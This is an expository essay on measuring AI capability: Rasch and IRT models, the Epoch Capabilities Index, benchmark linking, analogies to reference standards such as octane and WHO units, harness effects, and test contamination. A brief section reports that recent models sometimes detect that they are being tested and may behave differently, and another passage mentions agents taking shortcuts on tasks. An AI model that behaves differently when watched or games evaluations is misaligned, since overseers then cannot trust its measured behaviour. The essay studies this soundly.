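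Items give the most information about a model's ability when their difficulty is close to that ability. In the Rasch model, one answer contributes information equal to P(1 − P), where P is the model's probability of answering correctly. The standard uncertainty of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. If a model has a 50 per cent chance on each of a hundred items, the total is 100 × 0.25 = 25 and the uncertainty is 0.20 logits. If its chance on each item is 95 per cent, the uncertainty rises to 0.46 logits.

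### Discrimination and guessing

The Rasch model assumes that every item separates strong from weak test-takers equally well. The two-parameter model drops that assumption and gives each item a *discrimination*, a:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance of success rises around the item's difficulty. For a test-taker one unit above that difficulty, the chance is 88 per cent when a = 2 and 62 per cent when a = 0.5. A badly worded question might have low discrimination, because strong models get it right only slightly more often than weak ones.

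The three-parameter model adds a floor, c, for guessing:

P = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

On a question with four options, c is about 0.25, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 62.5 per cent of the time. Without this floor, lucky guesses by weak models would inflate their estimated ability. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, also use a fourth parameter called feasibility, a ceiling on any model's chance of success on the question. A wrong answer key would lower this ceiling.

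Each added parameter takes more data to estimate. Under the Rasch model, the order of the items from easy to hard is the same for every test-taker, but adding a discrimination parameter removes this property. Items that differ in discrimination have curves that cross, so the easier of two items for a weak model can be the harder one for a strong model. Wang and colleagues chose the Rasch model for this reason.

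### Why something has to be fixed

Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so it changes no predicted answer. No amount of data can therefore determine where zero belongs on the scale. In the two-parameter model, data can't determine the unit either, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination also changes no prediction. The Rasch model avoids the problem with the unit only because it sets every discrimination to 1.

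The analyst therefore has to fix one number in the Rasch model and two in the others. The analyst can, for example, set the average ability to zero or pick an *anchor*, an item or model whose value stays fixed. Either choice is a convention, and two analysts who calibrate separate tests will generally end up with different zeros. An ability of 1.5 may then describe very different models on the two scales.

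### Linking two tests

*Linking* puts such results on one scale. Suppose two Rasch-calibrated tests share three items, with difficulties of 0.3, 1.1 and 1.9 on the first scale and −0.5, 0.3 and 1.1 on the second. Each shared item is 0.8 lower on the second scale, so adding 0.8 to every value on that scale aligns the two. In the two-parameter model, the units may also differ, so the analyst also compares how widely the shared items' difficulties spread on each scale.

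Two tests with no items in common can share test-takers instead. If the same five models average 1.2 on the first scale and 0.4 on the second, the correction is again 0.8. The difference between each model's two scores is also a separate estimate of the correction, so the estimates can be compared. If four are near 0.8 and the fifth is 2.0, the fifth model may have seen one test's questions or have an unusual strength.

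A frozen model doesn't tire or learn between two exams, as human test-takers can. Linking through models also suits secret tests, because two evaluators can each run the same reference models on their own questions and exchange only the results. Linking through shared questions would expose those questions to more people, because they would have to appear in both tests.

### Thirty-eight benchmarks on one scale

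Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked existing benchmarks in this way, with ordinary published models as the shared test-takers. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used the two-parameter formula with a whole benchmark in place of a single item:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the difficulty.

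The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent set-up, and others came from outside sources, whose set-ups vary. Ho and colleagues dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect one benchmark to another. They then fitted the formula by least squares, choosing the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values.

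To fix the scale's zero and unit, they gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That left 253 numbers to estimate: 179 capabilities, plus a difficulty and a slope for each of the other 37 tests. The estimated capabilities were 1.60 for GPT-4, 1.81 for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.65 for GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting. From these values, the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 86 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 93 per cent for GPT-5.

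In cross-validation, which predicts scores left out of the fit, the formula explained 86 per cent of the variation, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. That is too rough to predict how two similar models will rank on one benchmark, but errors on different benchmarks partly cancel in the capability estimate. The fit was better for benchmarks with more data, with an average R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.71 for those with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. A straight line cut off at 0 and 100 per cent fitted as well as the S-curve, so these data don't show that the logistic shape is the right one.

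Ho and colleagues also tried anchoring the scale to a different benchmark, which changed the estimates very little. In the main analysis, capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. When they dropped benchmarks at random and refitted 100 times, the rise was between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95 per cent of the runs. They also compared benchmarks that major developers report with benchmarks that they don't. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

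Ho and colleagues list several weaknesses in their scale. It inherits the faults of the benchmarks, including wrong answer keys, a bias towards mathematics and reasoning, and scores that depend on the harness. They think they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all models score close to zero on them and so fall on the flat part of the curve. The formula also has no parameter for guessing, although random guessing scores about 25 per cent on a four-option test.

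### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains a public version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The raw values are small decimals with no obvious meaning, so Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It calls the scale arbitrary and says that only comparisons between models are meaningful.

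The raw values in the paper show how the conversion works. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1.81 becomes 130 and GPT-5's 2.65 becomes 150, so 0.84 raw units correspond to 20 points:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − 1.81) / 0.84

A model with a raw capability of 2.23 lies halfway between the two and gets 140. GPT-4, at 1.60, gets 125, and WinoGrande's difficulty moves from 0 to about 87. One raw unit now equals about 23.8 points, so WinoGrande's slope has to shrink from 1 to 0.042 to keep the predictions the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's expected score on WinoGrande, now σ(0.042 × 43), is still about 86 per cent.

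This reproduces the arithmetic but not the published index, which uses newer data. The upper anchor also differs slightly, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* assigns 150 to GPT-5 on its medium setting, whereas the paper's 2.65 is for the high setting.

The slopes show which benchmarks are useful for which models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near 145 more sharply, while WeirdML is informative over a wider range.

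In 2026 Epoch AI replaced its single best fit with a Bayesian one, which computes many sets of values that are plausible given the scores. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents better-justified uncertainties as a main benefit. The program first sets a temporary scale on which the difficulties sum to zero and the slopes have a geometric mean of 1. It then rescales each plausible set so that the two anchor models score 130 and 150. A model's ECI is its average over all the sets, with an interval that has a 90 per cent probability of containing its value.

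The two anchor models' scores have no uncertainty because they are fixed by definition. Rescaling carries any uncertainty about the gap between the anchors into the other models' intervals, and this uncertainty grows with distance from the anchors. If the fit made the raw gap 5 per cent too small, for example, a model reported at 174 should have been at about 172.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the index. When Hong tested both models on Epoch AI's own work, neither met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. A record ECI therefore shows that a model is ahead of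 others, but not how well it would do a given job.

The Bayesian fit also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues found a 72 per cent probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99 per cent probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities depend on the formula and the choice of benchmarks being right.

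Capability estimates for the strongest models are less precise when benchmarks are saturated. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the index. A score of 50 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, would place a model at 161.6 ± 0.75, while 95 per cent would place it at 176 ± 4. The S-curve reaches 100 per cent only at infinite capability, so Epoch AI replaces any score above 99.9 per cent with 99.9 per cent before fitting. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on that choice.

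### What whole benchmarks hide

Ho and colleagues used whole benchmarks rather than individual questions because many developers and evaluators publish only an average score. This let them cover more benchmarks over a longer period than earlier item-level studies. However, it also makes the result depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. If a benchmark were split into two similar halves, each with its own published score, the same questions would count twice in the fit.

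Benchmarks with very different items can also produce the same average score. For example, one benchmark might have only items with a Rasch difficulty of 0, while another has half its items at −3 and half at +3. A model with an ability of 0 scores 50 per cent on both. A model with an ability of 1 scores 73 per cent on the first but only 55 per cent on the second, because it answers nearly all the easy items correctly but few of the hard ones. As ability increases, scores on the second benchmark rise in two steps, which a single S-curve can't fit. An analyst with the item-level answers would see the two groups immediately. They could also find faulty items, or choose new sets of questions with a known difficulty from an *item bank*, a store of items with known statistical properties.

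Zhou and colleagues analysed 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks with the four-parameter model. Few questions had a difficulty above 1.0, while the strongest models in the study, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.0. Most of the questions were therefore too easy to separate those models. Their method, which uses neural networks to estimate the parameters, correctly predicted about 80 per cent of the answers held back for testing, compared with 71 or 72 per cent for most conventional methods.

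But they had only 12 models, so they had to estimate four properties of each item from at most 12 answers. When they refitted random subsets of the items, the new estimates correlated with the originals at 0.74 to 0.95. These correlations are high enough to describe a benchmark as a whole, but 12 answers are hardly enough for a custodian to certify a single item.

### Calibrating items with a panel of reference models

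Wang and colleagues get more information from a small panel of models by asking each model the same question many times. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, builds a separate Rasch scale for each of four behaviours: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look harmful, following instructions with constraints, and resisting *sycophancy* (here, keeping to a correct answer when the user argues against it). The panel has nine open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

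Each item combines a plain request with up to three additions that make it harder, such as a role-play, a length limit or a persuasive rebuttal. Wang and colleagues generated 500 candidate items per scale and gave each one to each panel model 40 times. They kept an item if at least one panel model passed it between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, because items that every model nearly always passes or fails provide little information. This left 183 to 416 items per scale. They then used the Rasch model to estimate each item's difficulty, setting the panel's average ability to zero.

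A new model takes a short adaptive test, in which the program picks each item based on the model's earlier answers, while the item difficulties stay fixed. If the model's ability falls outside the panel's range, a search program generates new items and keeps those that the model passes about half the time. The panel, which has already answered the old items, then attempts the new ones. Because the panel's abilities are known, its answers place the new items on the old scale, and the program estimates the new model's ability again.

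Wang and colleagues removed each panel model in turn and refitted to see how much the scale depended on any one of them. The order of the items hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.978. The typical item moved by about 0.1 logits, although one item in twenty moved by more than 0.34 to 0.52 logits, depending on the scale. The removed model's own ability never changed by more than 0.082 logits. The shifts in difficulty were still 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as chance would produce if the Rasch model were exactly right, so the relative difficulty of the items varies somewhat between panel models.

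The search for new items worked reasonably well. When Wang and colleagues tried it on the panel models, it gave stronger models harder items, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. They then tested five models from families outside the panel on all four scales. Seven of the 20 results fell outside the panel's range, and they generated new items for six of those. The table gives the estimates in logits, first from all the original items and then from only those in the short test.

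| Model and scale | Panel's range | Before new items (all / short) | After new items (all / short) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B, harmful requests | −0.76 to 1.05 | 3.60 / 4.91 | 3.28 / 3.12 |
| phi-4, harmful requests | −0.76 to 1.05 | 2.19 / 2.76 | 2.26 / 2.80 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, harmful requests | −0.76 to 1.05 | 1.78 / 2.11 | 1.79 / 2.01 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B, harmless requests | −1.27 to 0.81 | −2.20 / −1.81 | −2.22 / −2.34 |
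| Falcon-H1R-7B, constrained instructions | −1.25 to 0.96 | 1.38 / 1.28 | 1.76 / 1.99 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, sycophancy | −2.44 to 2.18 | 3.13 / 1.78 | 2.96 / 2.35 |

The new items brought the two estimates closer together in five of the six cases, but they still differ by 0.12 to 0.61 logits, while the stated standard errors are only 0.02 to 0.05. Those errors assume that the item difficulties are known exactly, which is least justified here. If Falcon, at about 3.3 on the scale for harmful requests, passes an item half the time, then by the Rasch formula the strongest panel model would pass it in about four of 40 attempts, and an average panel model in one or two. The estimate of the item's difficulty then depends on a handful of passes. A custodian could fix this by adding a stronger frozen model to the panel, which would be more reliable than extending the scale with models that nearly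 always fail.

The word "ability" also fits some of these scales poorly. Falcon scored far above the panel at refusing harmful requests and far below it at answering harmless ones, as would be expected of a model that refuses too readily. Wang and colleagues keep the scales separate; combining them into a single safety score would have hidden this pattern.

### Is one ability enough?

The ECI compresses everything into one number. Ho and colleagues say the assumption behind it is false, but they argue that the number is still useful because it predicts most benchmark scores well. One way to test the assumption is to look at the *residuals*, the differences between actual and predicted scores. If one ability were enough, the residuals would look like random noise.

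On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. They also cite Greg Burnham, who analyzed nearly the same data and found that two components explained most of the variation. The first was close to general capability, and the second, which Burnham named "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

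Newer models also differ in their strengths. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for some subjects, on the same scale as the general one. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in general capability, 166 to 164, but behind it in software engineering, 164 to 167. A buyer who used the general index to choose between them for programming would have picked the model that scored lower in software engineering.

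The most direct test is in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026), which replaced the single ability with four. The four are named after the benchmarks that depended on them most: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA", meaning older question-answering tests. The four-ability model predicted left-out scores far better than the one-ability model, by about 1,000 ± 33 on the paper's measure of predictive accuracy.

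That gain overstates the problem for comparisons among AI models, because the data also included human test-takers. People find abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions hard, while many models show the reverse, so no single ranking of difficulty can fit both. The four abilities are also uncertain, because only 6 per cent of the possible scores existed. Repeated fits produced different sets of abilities until the group added assumptions, such as that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. The axis for older tests has almost no data from recent models. One ability is clearly too few, but the present scores aren't enough to determine how many there should be.

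Uneven abilities also affect linking. Suppose most of the models connecting a coding benchmark to the others are unusually good at code. Their high scores will make the benchmark's estimated difficulty too low, so the ability estimate for an ordinary model that gets 40 per cent on it will also be too low. A reference panel drawn from several developers would reduce this bias. Separate scales for coding, mathematics and vision would reduce it further, but each scale would need enough shared models to link its benchmarks.

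## Can there be a reference when capability has no agreed unit?

NIST certifies the mercury in a sample of fish tissue as a mass of mercury per gram of fish. Mercury exists whether or not anyone prepares the sample, so if every vial broke, chemists could prepare another, measure it in the same unit and compare the new value with the old. Scales of AI ability don't measure a quantity that exists independently of the tests, so without those tests, new ones would have no quantity called capability to measure. A logit depends on the test items, and an ECI point depends on the benchmarks and on the two models that Epoch AI chose to fix.

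The lack of an agreed unit is a more serious problem than an arbitrary zero. The Celsius zero is arbitrary too, but mercury and alcohol thermometers can be checked against each other because physics defines temperature independently of either liquid. Reasoning has no such agreed definition, so when two "reasoning" benchmarks rank the same models differently, nobody can say which one is wrong. Uncertainty is also hard to interpret, since a certificate's uncertainty is a range around a true value, and a model's reasoning ability may not have one. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) likewise argues that benchmarks, unlike rulers, indirectly measure abstract constructs that have no definite metric.

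### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

This is a problem of what social scientists call *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications that criticise benchmarks and finds that many benchmarks don't clearly define what they measure, so nobody can check whether they succeed. One of its examples is an image classifier that appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but was detecting chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20 per cent when researchers removed the images that showed drains.

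*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports how common such weaknesses are. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 per cent of the benchmarks defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so about 41 per cent of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Only 53 per cent offered any evidence of validity, and only 16 per cent compared results using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, which a certificate would require.

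A benchmark with a poor definition might still measure something distinct. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two reasoning benchmarks often ranked the models no more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did, although they should have if reasoning and knowledge were separate quantities. The paper also fitted Rasch models to pairs of benchmarks, once with a single shared ability and once with a separate ability for each benchmark, and compared how well the two versions predicted held-out answers. Using separate abilities improved the paper's measure of accuracy slightly less for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark (0.011) than for two reasoning benchmarks (0.016).

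Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks and found that a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. They also examined BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy tracked scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on other bias benchmarks.

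Some concepts were much easier to distinguish, such as refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones, where treating the two as separate abilities gave a gain of 0.062. Desai and colleagues didn't remove the effect of general ability before comparing concepts, so it could be hiding a real difference between reasoning and knowledge.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) gives some idea of how large that general component is. It used data on 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks from a leaderboard whose operator tests every model with the same harness. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Among the 96 configurations with a full set of scores, one component accounted for 79 per cent of the variation. But a model's release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor, so the benchmarks agree partly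 because newer models do better at everything. Several factors also predicted left-out scores a little better than one did, at least with the linear methods that fitted best. This agreement is evidence against the claim that benchmark scores are meaningless, but it doesn't supply a unit, and twelve benchmarks that all overlooked the same ability would also agree.

### Borrowing a unit from human work

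One way round the problem is to borrow a unit from outside AI testing. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) writes this *time horizon* as

th = f⁻¹(θ*)

where f converts human time into difficulty for AI and θ* is the difficulty at which the model has an even chance of success. The answer comes out in minutes or hours, which look like proper units.

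The minutes, however, measure how long tasks take people. They describe the model only through f, which has to be estimated from a particular set of tasks. According to the paper, equal jumps on the scale can represent different amounts of progress if f behaves differently for longer tasks than for shorter ones. Suppose the eight-hour tasks in a test need sustained planning, while the sixteen-hour ones are long mainly because they are repetitive. A model could then go from eight hours to sixteen with far less improvement than it needed to go from one hour to two. The horizon is easier to interpret than a logit, but it still depends on the choice of tasks.

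### Scales that rest on a sample or a procedure

Many areas of measurement have long had reference standards but no independent unit. Petrol, for example, is rated by how well it resists knock, a damaging rattle that can occur when some of the fuel in an engine ignites before the flame reaches it. By convention, iso-octane, which resists knock well, has an octane number of 100, and n-heptane, which knocks easily, has an octane number of 0. A technician runs the petrol in a standard single-cylinder engine with adjustable compression, then finds the mixture of the two reference fuels that knocks equally hard. If that mixture is 95 per cent iso-octane by volume, the petrol's octane number is 95.

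Nothing in physics corresponds to one octane point, and a fuel's score depends on the test method. The "research" method runs the engine at 600 revolutions a minute, and the "motor" method runs it at 900 with a hotter intake. The same petrol may score 95 on the first and 85 on the second. Mixtures of the two reference fuels score the same on both because they define both scales. For fuels better than pure iso-octane, the technician extends the scale above 100 by comparing them with iso-octane that contains measured amounts of a lead compound. Drivers don't need to know any of this, because the number predicts well enough whether a fuel will knock in their cars.

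Medicine has a similar arrangement for substances that chemists can't reduce to a single molecule. For example, the body produces thyroid-stimulating hormone in several molecular forms, so there is no pure substance to weigh out as a standard. Instead, the World Health Organization (WHO) issues ampoules of a purified extract from pooled human pituitary glands. Theodorsson (2023) explains in *Reference materials and reference measuring systems* that an International Unit is an arbitrarily chosen amount of the first batch of such a material, characterised by its biological activity. The assigned value has no calibration uncertainty because it is true by definition, like the 130 and 150 that fix the ECI. Theodorsson thinks that probably more than half of the substances medical laboratories now measure are complex mixtures of this kind.

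Several laboratories test each candidate WHO reference material in a collaborative study, and an expert committee then decides whether to adopt it, according to WHO's *Providing International biological reference standards*. When a batch runs low, laboratories calibrate the next one against it, so the unit remains in use after the original ampoules run out. In May, WHO (2026) issued new rules for the whole process, replacing guidance from 2004.

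### When the carbon standard ran out

The scale for carbon isotopes shows how such an arrangement can go wrong. Carbon has a common form, carbon-12, and a rarer, heavier one, carbon-13. Geochemists report the ratio R between them as a difference from a standard, in parts per thousand (‰):

δ = (R of sample / R of standard − 1) × 1,000

The standard's ratio is about 0.01118, so a sample with a ratio of 0.01090 has a δ of about −25‰.

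The original standard was a fossil belemnite, a relative of the squid, from the Pee Dee rock formation in South Carolina. Researchers soon used it up, turned to substitutes, and later agreed on a hypothetical material called Vienna Pee Dee Belemnite (VPDB). NBS 19, a crushed white marble, anchored the scale with an assigned value of +1.95‰. It has also run out, and IAEA-603 has replaced it, with an assigned value of +2.46‰.

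One fixed point sets the zero but doesn't correct for an instrument that stretches or compresses the scale. In 2006 geochemists therefore added a second fixed point to the δ13C scale, a lithium carbonate called LSVEC, at −46.6‰. *New guidelines for δ13C measurements* (2006) reported that using two fixed points could make measurements 39 to 47 per cent more consistent.

In 2017 the international commission responsible for isotopic abundances noted that LSVEC absorbs carbon dioxide from the air, which changes its isotope ratio over time. According to CIAAW's *Carbon Isotope Materials*, the commission no longer recommends LSVEC but still tells laboratories to use at least two suitable reference materials. Suppose a laboratory's LSVEC has drifted to −46.2‰ and the laboratory still enters −46.6‰. Its software stretches the distance between the anchors from 48.15 to 48.55 units, so an oil with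 a true value of −30.00‰ is reported as −30.27‰, even though the instrument is working correctly. The error is close to zero for samples with values near that of NBS 19.

Replacing the anchor was awkward because years of published results depended on it. Hélie, Adamowicz-Walczak and colleagues (2021), in *Discontinuity in the Realization of the Vienna Peedee Belemnite Carbon Isotope Ratio*, describe a break in the scale itself. One option set out in slides on the BIPM website was to adopt new carbonates, reassess all the other reference materials and put the year in the scale's name. Specialists have since agreed to recognise two carbon scales, one with LSVEC and one without. Results can be converted between them, but the conversion adds some uncertainty.

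The carbon scale is a weaker answer to the objection than octane or the International Unit, because a ratio of atoms is a real quantity that chemists can measure without any belemnite. They use the artefact because comparing two samples is much more precise than measuring either ratio outright. The carbon scale does show how much work it takes to maintain an artefact-based scale.

### What AI evaluators could copy

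All these scales depend on a fixed procedure. An octane number is ambiguous by about ten points if the method isn't named, and a model's score can be ambiguous by more if the harness isn't named. A reference value for AI would therefore be something like "62.0 per cent on this item set with version 3 of this harness", not a measurement of the model's reasoning ability.

Reference standards also need a plan for replacement. WHO calibrates a new batch against the old one before the old one runs out, whereas users of the Pee Dee fossil had to find substitutes as it ran out. A frozen model's files don't run out, but the model eventually becomes too weak to be informative, and its custodian would have to choose and calibrate a successor before then.

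The most important condition is probably a stated intended use. Theodorsson says that an international standard can serve as a calibrator only if its developers define the quantity clearly in relation to its medical purpose. For AI, this would mean replacing "measures reasoning" with a claim that could turn out false, such as "predicts which of two models will fix more bugs in code of this kind". Evaluators could then check the prediction against real repair work, much as engineers can check octane numbers against knock in real cars. Such a scale doesn't need a unit independent of the tests.

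On this reading, the objection defeats a certificate for general capability, because no single use could show whether the value was right. It is much weaker against a certificate for a narrow purpose.

### Commutability

Even a reference for a narrow purpose can mislead if it responds to the measuring procedure differently from the things people want to measure. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025) explain in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification* that a material is *commutable* if different measuring systems all respond to a given amount of the substance in it as they would to the same amount in an ordinary sample. They stress that a material is commutable only for particular pairs of procedures.

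Cytomegalovirus, for example, can be dangerous after a transplant, and doctors may start treatment when its level in a patient's blood passes a threshold. Laboratories measure that level in either plasma or whole blood, and WHO supplies a standard made of freeze-dried virus so that their results can be compared. Jones, Webb and colleagues, most of whom worked at the company that makes one of the tests, diluted the standard in both liquids (*Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices*, 2016). On a logarithmic scale, it measured 3.92 in plasma and 3.50 in whole blood, so the whole-blood result was lower by a factor of about 2.5. The plasma dilution still measured 3.91 when they processed it by the whole-blood procedure, so the blood itself seemed to cause the lower result.

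They then diluted samples from 20 patients in the same two liquids. Unlike the standard's results, the patients' results hardly differed. If the company had calibrated its whole-blood test with the standard in whole blood, the test would have corrected for a loss that doesn't occur in patient samples and reported about 2.5 times too much virus. The company calibrated with the standard diluted in plasma instead.

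### Harness changes that help one model and hurt another

A reference model can fail in the same way when a laboratory changes its harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four general-purpose agent harnesses. On 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 57 per cent in the OpenHands harness and 30 per cent in PI. GPT-6 Astra did better in PI, solving 60 per cent of the tasks there and 49 per cent in OpenHands.

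Suppose a laboratory had moved from OpenHands to PI and used GPT-6 Astra as its reference. The reference would have gained 11 points, so the laboratory would have concluded that PI inflates scores and subtracted 11 points from every model's score. This would have lowered Claude's score from 30 to 19, but the score comparable with the old results was 57.

Chance can't easily explain the reversal. The gap between the two models shifted by 38 points, and the standard uncertainty of that shift would be only about 12 points even if the four scores had come from separate samples of tasks. But Li and colleagues singled out this contrast because it was especially sharp, so a typical change of harness probably has a smaller effect.

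The recorded runs suggest how such differences arise. PI's command line has no default time limit, and 34 runs on two of the benchmarks hung on their last command. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most of its commands in PI. OpenHands stops a run when the model repeats the same failing action. This rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command with a required part missing. A reference model that never makes this mistake would never trigger the rule, so running it would not show how the rule affects Kimi K3.

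The problem is worse when the reference and the model under test come from different generations. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared public results on the software test SWE-bench Verified in *Beyond the Model*. Moving from a minimal harness to OpenHands raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 13.6 points but raised the score of its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, by only 5.5. A laboratory that used the older model to correct for the change would have overcorrected the newer model's score by about 8 points.

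Newer models don't always depend less on the harness, so a custodian can't simply allow for a reference model's age. When Hu and colleagues had models build whole programs from scratch, only the latest models they tested, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better in the more elaborate of two harnesses. *Harness-Bench* (2026) points to the same difficulty. It ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. On one measure of success, the higher-scoring models varied less between harnesses (a correlation of −0.73), but on another the relationship almost disappeared (+0.16).

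*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three harnesses on seven models and found no difference between any two when it averaged over the models. Effects appeared in particular pairings of harness and model, and their direction changed with the model. Averaging over a panel of models would therefore protect a laboratory's general conclusions about a harness, but not the result for a single new model, which is usually what the laboratory has to report.

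Custodians could test for commutability as Jones and colleagues did. They would run a range of current models in the old and new harnesses, fit a line through the pairs of scores, and check whether the reference model falls inside the 95 per cent prediction interval. Li and colleagues ran five models in both OpenHands and PI, but that is too few for this test, and the scores are too scattered. A line fitted to the models' Terminal-Bench scores has a prediction interval of about ±52 points at its narrowest, so nearly any reference model would pass. With that much scatter, it is more honest to rerun the models in the new harness than to convert their old scores.

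When the scatter is smaller, a correction may be possible. Theodorsson describes how laboratories can keep using a non-commutable material if they calculate a correction factor from real patient samples and add its uncertainty to the final result. For AI, the correction would be calculated from current models, and the certificate would name the harnesses and kinds of model it covers. A reference model from 2024 might still reveal a broken scoring script, but its certificate shouldn't extend to a 2026 agent unless someone has shown that the two respond alike.

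### Models that recognise a test

A language model may detect from the prompt or surrounding files that it is being tested, and then behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Laboratory serum doesn't have this problem, because it reacts the same way whether a technician is checking the equipment or testing a patient. The output of recent models sometimes includes a suspicion that they are being evaluated. Even if an older reference model that seldom detects tests got its certified score in every laboratory, that would not be evidence that a newer model behaves the same way in ordinary use as it does in the test.

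## What happens when test questions leak into training data?

Evaluators call it *contamination* when test items, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data or in material the model can look up during the test. A model that recognises the questions can score higher without being more capable. Laboratory practice offers little help with this problem, because publishing the certified value of a serum sample doesn't change the sample.

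### Four routes to a better score

The simplest way for test questions to leak is for the training data to include verbatim copies of them. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, where benchmark questions often appear with their answers.

Leaked questions are harder to find when somebody has reworded them, translated them, or used a model to write practice problems based on them. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, cites evidence that searches for matching text miss both reworded questions and datasets derived from benchmarks.

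A model can also be trained on tasks that closely resemble those in a test without seeing any test items. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish this from leakage and don't regard it as malpractice. Some researchers do it deliberately. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a program that scores web documents by their resemblance to benchmark examples and keeps the top 10 per cent of the text for training.

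Finally, a model with web access may find the answers online during the test. This depends on the test conditions rather than the model's training, so an evaluator can prevent it by blocking web access or detect it by checking which pages the model opened. A frozen reference model with the same tools could find the same pages, so its score might rise too.

### How much a leak adds

Suppose a model's true success rate is p, a share c of the items has leaked, and the model answers leaked items correctly at rate m. Its score is then:

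(1 − c)p + cm = p + c(m − p)

With p = 0.50, c = 0.20 and m = 0.95, the score is 0.59 instead of 0.50. A better model with a true rate of 0.58 and no access to the leak would now rank below the contaminated model. If every item's difficulty equals the contaminated model's true ability, the leak also raises that model's estimated ability on the Rasch scale by about 0.36 logits.

The same leak helps a strong model less. At p = 0.90 it adds only one point, because the model would have answered most of the leaked items correctly anyway. The formula assumes that the leaked items are as hard as the rest. If they are easier, the inflation is smaller.

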